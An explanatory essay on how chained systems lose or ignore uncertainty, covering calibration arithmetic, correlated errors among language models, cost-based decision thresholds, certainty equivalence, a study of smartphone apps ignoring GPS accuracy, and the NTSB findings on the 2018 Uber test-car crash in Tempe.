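# Systems that fail because downstream modules ignore the uncertainty they are given

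## Why a chain of calibrated components can still be overconfident

Many automated systems are chains in which each component works on the output of the one before it. In an automated car, one program labels an object in the camera image, another predicts where the object will go, and a third decides whether to brake. Some components also estimate the uncertainty of their output. A chain can fail even when those estimates are accurate, because the next component, or the person who reads the result, acts on the best guess and ignores the uncertainty. Engineers and economists encountered this problem long before language models existed, and they worked out when ignoring the uncertainty does no harm.

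Suppose a car will not start, and a mechanic says she is 80% sure that the battery is dead. If about 80 of every 100 cars that get this verdict from her do have a dead battery, she is calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match the frequencies. "Battery" without the 80% is a point estimate, a single best guess with no statement of how far it may be off. The mechanic is upstream, the clerk who orders the part is downstream, and the hand-off is the moment when her diagnosis becomes his order. Suppose the order form has room for one part but not for the 80%. Although nobody at the garage has made a false statement, the owner collects the car with its new battery and drives into the mountains that night with a one-in-five chance that the real fault is still there.

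Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. By the usual definition, a component is calibrated if, for every confidence p that it uses, a fraction p of the predictions it makes with that confidence are correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives this definition and adds that a constant forecast can meet it. A mechanic who knew only that 60% of cars that won't start need a new battery, and who told every customer "battery, 60%", would be perfectly calibrated but would tell them nothing about their own car. Calibration also holds only for the kind of input on which it was measured, and in a chain the inputs change.

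### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a pipeline has three stages, each of which is right 90% of the time when its input is right and always reports 90% confidence. Suppose also that a wrong input always gives a wrong output. Out of 1,000 cases, the first stage gets 900 right, the second gets 810 of those right, and the third gets 729 of those right. The final output has a reported confidence of 90% but is right only about 73% of the time.

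Each stage's 90% is the probability that the stage is right given a good input, but the user at the end of the chain reads it as the probability that the output is right. *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules* (2023) describes the same mismatch in terms of data. Developers calibrate a downstream module on clean inputs, but in the assembled system it receives an upstream module's imperfect predictions. The less accurate those predictions are, the further the module's inputs drift from the ones it was calibrated on. The third stage is therefore calibrated when tested on its own, but in the chain its 90% predictions are right 73% of the time.

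Multiplying the three figures is valid here because each is conditional on every earlier stage being right. Lin and colleagues point out that a product of such conditional probabilities is exact, no matter how the stages' errors depend on one another. The product shrinks as the chain gets longer. Ten stages at 90% have a 35% chance of all being right, and fifty stages at 99% have about a 61% chance.

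The 73% figure assumes that no stage can recover from a wrong input, so a real system may do better. If each later stage corrected half of the wrong inputs it received, the three-stage chain would be right about 84% of the time. Lin and colleagues exempt software agents that retry a failed step or revise their plan, because these agents can still succeed after an early failure.

An early measured case comes from language processing, where Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006), in *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*, described the standard design of the time as a "greedy 1-best" pipeline, in which every stage passes on only its top answer. They cite a system that used a grammatical analysis of a sentence to work out who did what to whom. It scored 91.2 when given correct analyses and 80.0 when given those of an automatic parser. They proposed drawing a random sample from each stage's distribution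 of answers, running the whole pipeline many times, and letting the final outputs vote, and they reported useful gains on two tasks. The eleven-point drop measures the harm done by wrong analyses. Passing the alternatives along could recover at most that much, since some sentences mislead the parser whatever later stages do with its second choices.

Finkel and colleagues also explain why a short list of the best few answers is only a partial cure. Each stage prunes the list again, so that in a ten-stage pipeline the last stage may receive little more than one guess from the first. (A prediction set, a list built to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, at least has a guarantee attached.)

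### Failing together

Suppose two modules are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 1% of cases, which is why a second opinion is useful. But suppose both modules treat the same doubtful premise as fact, the premise is false 10% of the time, and neither module makes any other mistake. Each module's error rate is still 10%, so measuring them separately would not reveal the problem, but both are now wrong in 10% of cases and the second opinion adds no information.

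Lin and colleagues give a general formula for two steps of any reliability. If each module is right 90% of the time and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, and the chance that both are right is 0.81 + 0.09ρ. Because correlation raises both figures, shared errors are harmful when one module exists to catch the other's mistakes, but they help when a task needs both steps to succeed, since more of the failures fall in the same runs. In Lin and colleagues' coin example, two steps that both succeed on heads succeed together half the time, not the quarter that multiplication suggests; if one needs heads and the other tails, they never succeed together. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the same survey found that multiplying the agents' success rates for single steps understated how often whole stretches of a run succeeded.

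The worry about shared premises therefore applies to checks, votes and second opinions, and it is serious for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both answered wrongly. With three wrong options, random choice would make them agree a third of the time, but the models agreed substantially more often, and one pair of closely related models reached 97%. Agreement was higher among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of the fifteen had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. This shows how little fifteen opinions can add,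 though the comparison is a little unfair to voting because a user has to know in advance which model is best.

Numerical estimates behave the same way. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough estimates of quantities and found that the errors of two draws on the same items correlated at 0.906 when both draws came from one model and at 0.591 when they came from different models. Asking the same model again therefore adds little information. Mistakes in the answer key could also produce this pattern, but removing the suspect items changed the models' average error per item by only about 5%. The cause is still unknown, since either similar training text or something about the questions would explain the correlation.

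Shared error can also cause overconfidence in a calculation that involves no voting. *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose* (Baral, 2026) simulates a robot that predicts where a moving obstacle will be in three seconds. One module estimates the obstacle's position with a typical error of 0.30 m, another estimates its speed with a typical error of 0.20 m/s, and each reports its own error correctly. The predicted position is the current position plus three times the speed. A planner that treats the two errors as independent adds their variances, 0.30² + (3 × 0.20)² = 0.45, and gets a typical error of 0.67 m. If the errors correlate at 0.9, the variance increases by 2 × 3 × 0.9 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.324, and the typical error is 0.88 m. The planner's 95% interval then contains the obstacle only 86.5% of the time. In 30,000 simulated crossings, collisions rose from 8.7 per 10,000 when the planner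 used the correct joint error to 39.7 when it assumed independence.

No downstream module could have corrected this from the two reports alone, because the same reports are compatible with a correlation of 0.9, zero or −0.9, and the right answer differs in each case. Someone has to measure the two errors together or assume the worst case. Baral tried both, and each brought collisions back down to between 7 and 8 per 10,000 at the high correlation. The study is a simulation with two modules and bell-shaped errors, and Baral presents it only as a demonstration of the mechanism.

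### How sure is sure enough to act

Lost uncertainty matters only if it would have changed what the downstream component did, which depends on how harmful each mistake is. Suppose needless braking does 1 unit of harm, a collision does 1,000, and braking always prevents the collision. If p is the probability of a collision when the car drives on, the expected harm is 1,000p from driving on and 1 − p from braking, because braking is needless only when no collision was coming. Braking is therefore less harmful on average once p exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

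A module that receives only the more likely label, "collision" or "no collision", cannot apply this rule. Whenever the probability of a collision is below 50%, it receives "no collision" and the car keeps driving.

| Probability of a collision | Average cost of braking | Average cost of driving on | Rule based on costs | Rule based on the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.9995 | 0.5 | drive on | drive on |
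| 1% | 0.99 | 10 | brake | drive on |
| 10% | 0.90 | 100 | brake | drive on |
| 40% | 0.60 | 400 | brake | drive on |
| 60% | 0.40 | 600 | brake | brake |

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule for setting the threshold. If correct decisions incur no loss, the threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. Equal losses give 50%, the threshold built into a standard classifier trained to maximize accuracy. An upstream module that sends only the label therefore fixes the downstream decision as if a needless stop were as bad as a crash.

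Elkan gives the example of a credit card company deciding whether to approve a purchase. Refusing a legitimate purchase costs the company $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole sum, and approving a legitimate one earns 2%. For a $1,000 purchase, refusing is the better choice once the probability of fraud passes about 3.8%, so the company should refuse some customers who are very probably honest.

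A system that brakes at a low probability of collision needs estimates that are well calibrated at low probabilities, where calibration is hard to check. It is easy to check whether events given an 80% probability happen 80% of the time. But among 1,000 situations that each carry a 0.1% risk of collision, the expected number of collisions is one, and there is a 37% chance of seeing none. A component can have an excellent record over the probabilities it usually reports and still be badly wrong at the low probabilities where the system decides whether to brake.

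Baral's simulation contains an odd result that makes sense in this light. When the errors of the two modules correlated at −0.9, so that they tended to cancel, the assumption of independence made the robot too cautious, and it had 1.7 collisions per 10,000 crossings. Supplying the correct uncertainty raised that to 164. The robot's instructions were to proceed whenever the predicted risk was below 5%, and with the correct figures it took the risk that it had permission to take. Honest uncertainty does not make a system safe if somebody has set the limit in the wrong place. (Planners for vehicles can write such a limit in as a chance constraint, a rule that a plan must keep the probability of a bad event below a set value.)

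Errors that are equally likely can also call for different actions. Lin and colleagues compare an agent that may open the wrong file with one that may send an email to the wrong person. The probability of error can be the same, but only the first mistake is easy to undo. They argue that the decision to intervene should depend on the expected gain from intervening compared with carrying on. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024) goes further and argues that a module's uncertainty score gets its meaning from this downstream use. On that view, a score of 0.02 need not be a probability, as long as the module that reads it has learned from the consequences which scores should make it brake.

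### When the best guess is enough

Acting on a single figure is sometimes right. Herbert Simon published the classic result, certainty equivalence, in 1956. Henri Theil extended it in 1957 in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, which showed that, under certain conditions, the best first action under uncertainty is the one that would be best if every uncertain quantity were sure to equal its mean. Klein's *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies* traces Simon's theorem to production planning at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, under contracts with the US military. The planners needed a rule that a middle manager could set up in a few hours with a desk calculator and a clerk could update in five minutes a month, so a rule that required the whole probability distribution of future demand would have been useless to them.

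Acting on the mean alone is optimal when the system responds linearly to actions and the penalty for error is quadratic, so that doubling an error quadruples the penalty. In the simplest case, someone must choose a number a before learning the value of an uncertain quantity W, whose mean is w, and the penalty is (a − W)². The average penalty is (a − w)² plus the variance of W. The choice of a doesn't affect the variance, so the best choice is a = w, however uncertain W is.

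The theorem justifies acting on the mean, but a module that outputs only a label passes on the most likely value instead. If W is 0 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise, the most likely value is 0 and the mean is 1. Choosing 1 gives an average squared error of 9, while choosing 0 gives 10. For a skewed risk such as a collision, the mean and the most likely value can be very far apart.

Uncertainty still does harm when certainty equivalence holds. QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence* computes the best decision rule for a small example as the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0 to 3. The rule stays the same, but the expected cost rises with the square of that standard deviation. The counterpart in control engineering is the separation principle, which covers linear systems with quadratic costs and bell-shaped noise, called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) systems. As *Optimization,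 Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, the best controller for these systems uses the formula for a perfectly known state, with the estimate in place of the state. The remaining cost comes from estimation errors, and no choice of control can reduce it. The uncertainty is still used in producing the estimate, because the Kalman filter, the algorithm that does this, relies on it to weight each new measurement.

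The guarantee does not hold outside these conditions. *Certainty equivalence* (2024), a lecture note, proves that when losses grow in proportion to the error and the choice of actions is restricted, acting on the mean can lead to up to three times the optimal loss. The braking problem has no such limit. At a collision probability of 40%, the rule based on the label leads to more than 600 times the loss from braking.

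Passing on uncertainty can be useful even when it doesn't change the immediate choice, because it shows whether to check further before choosing. Aldridge (2026) gives an example in *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance*. The cost of taking an offer is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 1. The mean cost is −0.5, so without more information the best decision is to accept, which earns 0.5 on average. Someone who could learn the true cost beforehand, and decline when it was positive, would earn two thirds on average. Inspection can therefore add at most one sixth, a figure that can't be calculated from the mean alone. The decision-stability margin, Aldridge's term for how much uncertainty the decision can bear, is one third here. If the spread were less than a third of its actual size, no possible cost would be high enough to make declining the better choice. A point estimate is safe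 to pass on alone when the real uncertainty stays within that margin.

An action can also gather information. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) studies systems in which the control input affects what the sensors can measure. The certainty-equivalent controller treats its estimate as true, so it gives no weight to keeping the system observable. In one example, it applies no input and can no longer observe part of the state. Depending on the case, certainty-equivalent control is optimal, suboptimal, or even a local maximum of the cost function.

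The best-known warning is *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978). A stability margin is the amount by which a real system can differ from the engineer's model before the controlled system becomes unstable. Controllers that measure the full state exactly were known to have generous margins. Doyle showed that no margin is guaranteed once the controller works from an estimate, and his abstract reads, in full, "There are none." His proof uses a system with only two state variables, in which suitable settings can make the margin arbitrarily small. Even with moderate settings, an actuator about 6% stronger than the model assumes destabilises the system. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010), such a controller may work very well when the true gain is 1 and be unstable at 0.9 or 1.1.

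Doyle's result is consistent with Simon and Theil's theorem, which covers uncertainty within the model about noise and the present state. His example concerns an error in the model itself, which the filter's covariance (its matrix of how widely, and in which directions, the estimate may be off) leaves out. The system can therefore go unstable even when a component sends a correct covariance and the controller is right to ignore it, because neither accounts for the possibility that the model is wrong. Hansen and Sargent show in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* that a decision-maker who distrusts the model can still optimise as if the future were known and then insert forecasts, but the distrust changes the forecasts.

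### Where the uncertainty goes missing

When the stakes do make the uncertainty relevant, a chain can lose it because someone doesn't send it, doesn't read it, or doesn't act on it. In the garage, the mechanic might write only "battery" on the job sheet, leaving out her doubt. She might write "battery, 80%", but nobody reads the percentage because the clerk's software has no field for it. Or the owner might read the note and head for the mountains anyway. Ignoring the note is a fault only because stalling there would be serious. For a drive around the block, a one-in-five chance of stalling may be acceptable.

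Chains of language models often do not pass uncertainty from one model to the next. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which language models act in turn as researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer, and each receives the previous model's text without confidence scores or sources. In its tests on financial analysis, adding a check at the end of the chain lowered the share of false claims that survived only from 60.7% to 58.4%. By then, the earlier rewriting had removed the information a checker would have needed.

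The other two losses are harder to tell apart from outside. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) proposes an alarm for what it calls a propagation failure, in which a step receives a low-confidence input and produces a high-confidence output without going back to check. The alarm goes off whether the step never read the score or read it and proceeded anyway. Varying the score while keeping the rest of the input identical helps to separate the two cases. If the step's internal record changes but its action does not, the score arrived but did not affect the decision. Confidence may also rise for a good reason, such as a document that settles the question, so a jump is suspicious only when no new evidence came in.

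Miscalibration in an upstream component is a different fault. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had coding agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 estimate whether finished programming work was correct. On average, they predicted success rates of 73%, 77% and 61%, respectively, but the actual rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. Halfway through long tasks, agents in *Last Step Matters* (2026) stated an average confidence of 77%, but they succeeded 31% of the time.

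Passing these estimates down the chain would not help much. In the coding study, 62% of the estimates for failed work were at 70% or higher, so a downstream rule to redo everything below 70% would have accepted most of the failures even though it used every score. The upstream estimates have to improve first. Rescaling them so that their average matches the actual success rate is not enough, because an agent that gave every job the average, 22%, would be calibrated but would not show which jobs to redo. Asking the agents to look for faults in the work was more effective, cutting the share of failures they confidently approved from 72% to 45%.

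## Smartphone apps that treat a GPS reading as a fact

A smartphone's location service sends an estimate of its possible error with every position, which is more useful downstream than the coding agents' inflated confidence figures. On Windows Phone, Microsoft's discontinued phone operating system, an app that requested the location received a latitude, a longitude and a "horizontal accuracy", the radius in metres of a circle that probably contained the phone. A programmer could use the latitude and longitude and ignore the accuracy, and the app would still run.

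*Uncertain&lt;T&gt;* (Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley, 2014) examined the 100 most popular Windows Phone apps and 100 Android apps, and found that 22% of the Windows Phone apps and 40% of the Android apps used GPS. Only 5% of the Windows Phone apps that used GPS read the error radius, and only one, Pizza Hut's, acted on it, by discarding positions when the error was growing. Since 5% of 22 apps is about one app, Pizza Hut's may have been the only one that read the radius. There is no matching figure for Android.

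These figures date back to at least April 2013, when they appeared in a technical report by Bornholt and colleagues, and nobody seems to have repeated the count since. They show how many apps ignore the uncertainty, but not how many work worse because of it. Ignoring it matters only where a few metres can change what the app does. A weather app needs to know only which town the phone is in, so an error of 30 m makes no difference.

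### How a 4 m error becomes a 59 mph walk

Many apps estimate speed by dividing the distance between two GPS positions by the time elapsed. According to Bornholt and colleagues, smartphone GPS at its best gives each position, or fix, a 95% chance of being within 4 m of the truth. If the errors in the two fixes are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 m. With one second between fixes, the speed may be off by about 5.7 metres per second (12.7 mph) in either direction, while people walk at only about 3 mph. Waiting five seconds between fixes would cut the uncertainty to about 2.5 mph.

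The three researchers recorded a real walk on a Windows Phone and computed the speed every second. The average was a plausible 3.5 mph, but the positions implied a running pace of more than 7 mph for a total of 35 seconds, with momentary speeds of 30, 33 and 59 mph, all faster than Usain Bolt's 24 mph over 100 m. With 4 m errors, the 59 mph reading would be more than eight standard deviations out, so at least one of the fixes behind it must have been far less accurate. The computed ranges for speed were extremely wide, so an app that read the radius could have flagged the speeds as unreliable.

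The paper's other example is hypothetical. Suppose the police used GPS to issue tickets in a 60 mph zone, again with fixes accurate to 4 m and taken a second apart. The measured speed would have a 95% range of 12.7 mph either way, which means a standard deviation of about 6.5 mph. If the error is bell-shaped, a driver whose true speed is 57 mph would be measured more than 3 mph too fast, and get a ticket, 32% of the time. If the police required 95% confidence that the driver was speeding, they would issue a ticket only above a measured speed of about 71 mph. The driver at 57 mph would then get a ticket less than 2% of the time, but a driver at 65 mph would avoid one about 80% of the time. As with braking, the right threshold depends on how bad a wrongful ticket is compared with a missed one.

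Assuming independent errors probably overstates the uncertainty in these speeds. *Why GPS makes distances bigger than they are* (2015) lists the main sources of error: delays as the signal crosses the atmosphere, imprecise satellite orbits, faults in the receiver, and reflections from nearby buildings. The first two barely change within a second, so they shift both fixes by nearly the same amount and mostly cancel in the subtraction. If the errors of the two fixes correlated at 0.9, the uncertainty would be 4 × √0.2 = 1.8 metres per second, or 4 mph, about a third of the original figure. Errors from reflections are less likely to cancel, because they can change abruptly as someone walks past a building.

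### One number with several meanings

Programmers who do read the radius can easily misread it. Bornholt and colleagues compared the map apps of a Windows Phone and an Android phone at the same spot. The Windows Phone app drew the larger circle even though its position was more accurate, with a standard deviation of 33 m against 39 m. Its circle had a 95% chance of containing the phone, compared with only 68% for the Android circle. The researchers had to reverse-engineer these percentages.

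Platforms still define the accuracy radius differently. Android's *Location* documentation now states that there is a 68% chance that the true location is within the radius. Apple describes its figure as a "radius of uncertainty" and gives no probability. When someone asked in *Location Accuracy*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, whether it was 68% or 95%, one participant pointed to an answer on another site that put it at 95–98%. A longer reply put it at roughly 63% to 68% under ideal circumstances and warned that actual errors may vary considerably. For web pages, Mozilla's *GeolocationCoordinates* page gives 95%. The table shows the radius each interface would report for the same bell-shaped error, with a standard deviation of 10 m both north–south and east–west.

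| Interface | Chance that the phone is inside the circle | Radius reported |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Phone (2014) | 95% | 24 m |
| Android | 68% | 15 m |
| iPhone, if the longer forum reply is right | 63% | 14 m |
| Web browser | 95% | 24 m |

A web page on an Android phone depends on two of these definitions at once. W3C's *ISSUE-49* (2009), a record kept by the body that sets web standards, contains the complaint that accuracy "can be very easily misinterpreted", and notes that under the specification the figure only "should" correspond to a 95% confidence level. In 2015 Giridhar Mandyam of the chip maker Qualcomm pointed out on a W3C mailing list that Android uses 68%, so a browser may not meet the 95% level. If the browser passes on Android's radius unchanged, the true position lies outside the circle about one time in three, rather than the one time in twenty that the page's author expects.

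The obvious repair is to send the radius with the probability that the true location lies within it. Thomson and Winterbottom (2015) set out an internet standard for doing so in *Uncertainty & Confidence*. But the radius and probability don't determine the shape of the error distribution. The 2013 report by Bornholt and colleagues shows three distributions with the same mean and 95% radius that give very different results when a program computes with them.

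### A type that holds a distribution

The remedy in the 2014 paper is a new data type, Uncertain, which holds a distribution of possible values instead of a single value. Programmers write arithmetic as before, but dividing distance by time now gives a distribution of speeds.

The demonstration is a fitness app that encourages people to walk faster than 4 mph. The ordinary version reads a position, waits five seconds, reads another and divides the distance by the time. It praises the user if the speed is above 4 mph and otherwise tells the user to speed up. In the new version, the positions, distance and speed all have the Uncertain type, and the app displays the mean speed. The condition for praise is still `Speed > 4`, but it now means that a speed above 4 mph is more likely than not. The condition for telling the user to speed up becomes `(Speed < 4).Pr(0.9)`, which requires a 90% chance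 that the user is below 4 mph. When neither condition holds, the app gives no message.

With GPS fixes accurate to 4 m and taken five seconds apart, the reprimand would appear only when the measured speed was below about 2.3 mph. With fixes one second apart, it would never appear, because even a measured speed of zero would be too uncertain to trigger it.

When the program reaches one of these conditions, it picks a possible true position at random around each fix, computes the speed between the two, and repeats. The share of speeds above 4 mph is the estimated probability. The 2013 version stored 10,000 such samples for every quantity, and adding two quantities took about a millisecond. The 2014 version draws samples in small batches and stops once a statistical test is conclusive or the number of samples reaches a cap, so close cases take more samples than clear ones.

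Programmers can use the type without choosing a threshold. The threshold then defaults to 50%, the same rule that kept the car driving at a 40% risk of collision.

Bornholt and colleagues rely on the experts who write the location library to supply the distribution, so that app programmers don't need to know statistics. Their GPS model divides the phone's 95% radius by √(ln 400), about 2.45, and uses the result as the standard deviation of a bell-shaped error in each direction. The whole distribution therefore comes from the one number that most apps ignored, and its accuracy depends on that number and the assumed shape.

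A bell curve is a doubtful model of GPS error. *Smoothing and Interpolating Noisy GPS Data with Smoothing Splines* (2019) reports that errors from a receiver left motionless for 12 hours had much longer tails than a bell curve has. A t-distribution with about four to six degrees of freedom fitted better. With five, errors of more than four times the curve's scale occur about once in 100 readings, while a bell curve of the same scale would produce them about once in 16,000. *GeoFusion* (2026) fits the spread of its error distribution to the satellite geometry, the vehicle's speed, the number of visible signals and the receiver's own ranging uncertainty. It also corrects a bias, since its fixes were about half a metre too far north on average.

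The type handles dependent errors that the program itself creates. If a program adds X to Y and then adds X again, the type treats both X's as the same uncertain quantity. But it treats separate inputs, such as two successive fixes, as independent unless an expert supplies their joint distribution. By default, the walking app therefore doesn't account for the slowly changing errors that successive fixes share.

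### What the trials measured

On the 15-minute test walk, the ordinary condition would have reported a pace above 7 mph for 30 seconds, and the more-likely-than-not condition for 4 seconds. The method as published seems unlikely to produce so large a drop. A random displacement is more likely to lengthen the distance between two points than to shorten it, so whenever the measured speed is above 7 mph, the model should give a better than even chance that the true speed is too. The new condition should therefore hold at least as often as the old one. Something else in the program presumably contributed to the drop.

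The same effect inflates the mean speed the app displays. If a phone with GPS fixes accurate to 4 m reported the same position twice, a second apart, the mean of the modelled speeds would be about 6.5 mph.

The researchers eliminated absurd speeds such as the 59 mph by adding a prior distribution, which describes which speeds are likely before any reading comes in. Their prior assumed that the user was walking, and it also made the ranges much narrower. That assumption can fail, for example when the user forgets to close the app and gets on a bus. Bornholt and colleagues are unhappy with how their library handles priors, because an app can't easily combine priors from different sources, such as a map and a calendar.

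The researchers didn't know the walker's true speed from second to second, so they ran another trial in which the truth was available. It used the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive, with random noise added to the readings of those neighbours. A program that treated the readings as exact made the wrong decision 8% of the time. A version with the Uncertain type made considerably fewer mistakes, and a third version, which also used the fact that every true reading is either 0 or 1, made none at the noise levels tested. The comparison favours the type, though, because the second program could read each sensor many times and the first only once. A phone app has one GPS fix for each moment, and drawing more samples from a model of its error adds no new information about where the phone is.

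The clearest result comes from image processing, where a small neural network approximated a standard formula for finding edges in pictures with an average error of only 3.4%. When a program used the network's output to decide whether each point was an edge, it found every real edge, but 36% of the edges it reported were false. When the program used a distribution instead of the single output and required an 80% probability before reporting an edge, only 1% of the reported edges were false, but it found just 71% of the real ones. The type lets the programmer choose this balance between false edges and missed ones, which is fixed when the program uses a single output.

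### Phones and languages since 2014

Uncertain has remained an add-on. *High Five* (2017) used it to recognise gestures. NSHipster's *Uncertain⟨T⟩*, an article for Apple programmers, describes a Swift version in which an app announces an arrival only if there is a 95% chance that the phone is within 100 m of the destination. In 2020 the report of a *Workshop on Quantification, Communication, and Interpretation of Uncertainty* still called for programming tools that represent and propagate uncertainty.

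Phones offer a simpler way to get walking speed. A GPS receiver can measure speed directly from the Doppler shift, the change in the satellite signals' frequency caused by movement. According to Android's documentation, this speed may be more accurate than one computed from successive positions. *Multimodal sensor data fusion for in-situ classification of animal behavior* (2022) used the receiver's speed for this reason when tracking animals. Android has offered a speed reading since its first version, so some of the apps in the survey could have avoided the worst errors without any statistics. Android 8.0, released in August 2017 according to a reference page by Logiqx, added an accuracy figure for the speed, again at 68% confidence. Apple's *speedAccuracy* gives a plus-or-minus figure with no stated probability.

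Apple also tells developers of workout apps to drop any position with a radius above 50 m, according to the same Logiqx page. This is a crude use of the radius, but most of the surveyed apps did not use it at all.

Ignoring the accuracy radius has become riskier because phones now blur some positions on purpose. Apple's *desiredAccuracy* page says that an app without permission for precise location gets reduced accuracy, whatever it asks for. A draft of W3C's *Geolocation* standard would let browsers coarsen a position to the nearest city or postal code. An app that treated such a position as exact could be wrong by several kilometres.

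## The 2018 Uber test-car crash in Tempe

A phone app that ignores the error radius usually just displays an absurd speed. An automated car's planning software decides whether to brake, so ignoring uncertainty there can be fatal.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. It had been driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

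The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash using system data it obtained from Uber. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists what one part of the software passed to the next in the seconds before the impact.

The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It gave each object one label: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", for unknown objects. The label determined the object's "goal". A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. The software combined this goal with the object's earlier positions to predict where it would go. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the planner changed course or braked.

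### The last 5.6 seconds

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | other | stays where it is | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays where it is | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between staying put and the left lane | none |
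| 2.6 | bicycle | stays where it is | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | none |
| 1.5 | other | stays where it is, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around it on the right |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | can no longer steer around it; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car had slowed by about 5 mph before the impact, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

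While her label kept changing, the woman was walking across the road, apparently at a steady pace. At the first detection she was about 3 m from the central reservation, and 1.7 seconds later she had just entered the left through lane. Based on the NTSB's lane widths, that lane began about 6 m from the central reservation, so she was moving at roughly 1.8 metres per second. Another 3.9 seconds at that pace would put her about 13 m across, and the car's lane ran from about 10 m to 14 m. By this calculation, a straight line through two of her positions was enough to predict the collision almost four seconds ahead, without any label. The calculation is this report's, not the NTSB's. A real tracker's position measurements are noisier, but it has many more than two.

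### Three rules that discarded doubt

Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. Until a second detection under the new label gave the woman a direction, the system usually predicted that she would stay where she was. Each change of label was a sign that the classification was uncertain, yet it made the software ignore her earlier positions, which didn't depend on the label and were the best evidence of where she was going.

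Losing the history explains only part of the failure. The label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and in that time the pedestrian would have walked about 2 m sideways. The system had more than a second of history from this period, but it still predicted that the bicycle would travel along the left lane. The goal that came with the label apparently outweighed the history.

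The software assigned no goal to an object it classified as "other", so it treated the object's current position as fixed and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's path. The software therefore made its most definite prediction when it was least sure what the object was. Following this rule 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass the pedestrian on the right, the direction in which she was walking.

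The remaining rule, which Uber called action suppression, applied once the system had recognised an emergency, defined as a situation in which avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. A low limit on this rate of change, called jerk, makes the brakes come on gradually. The system held back its braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. If braking within the two limits could then prevent the collision, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe.

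Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because of false alarms. An experimental system sometimes detects hazards that do not exist, and a car that brakes hard for each of them risks being hit from behind. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say whether needless braking caused any of these rear-end crashes.

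The NTSB accepted that a brief delay "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a developmental system, but it objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake once a crash had become unavoidable. The delay's trigger was also a problem. A rule that weighs the harm from braking against the harm from colliding takes the probability of a collision into account, but Uber's delay depended on how hard the car would have to brake. It therefore applied when there was the least time to spare, even if the hazard was certain.

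The system also gave the operator no signal when the delay began. Uber relied on her to judge whether the hazard was real, but the car first sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

### Could the car have stopped?

If the system had decided to brake 2.6 seconds before impact, when it first applied the label "bicycle", the car would have needed about 42 m to stop. This is again the author's estimate from the NTSB's figures. The car was travelling at 44.6 mph, or 19.9 metres per second. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, the deceleration would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². In that time the car would have covered about 26 m and slowed to 15 metres per second. It would then have needed another 15² / (2 × 7), or about 16 m, to stop.

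The NTSB puts the car 243 feet (74 m) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. It covered 26 m in the next 1.3 seconds, which left 48 m. (Adding up the recorded speeds gives closer to 50 m.) The car could therefore have stopped about 6 m short of the pedestrian without exceeding its own limits.

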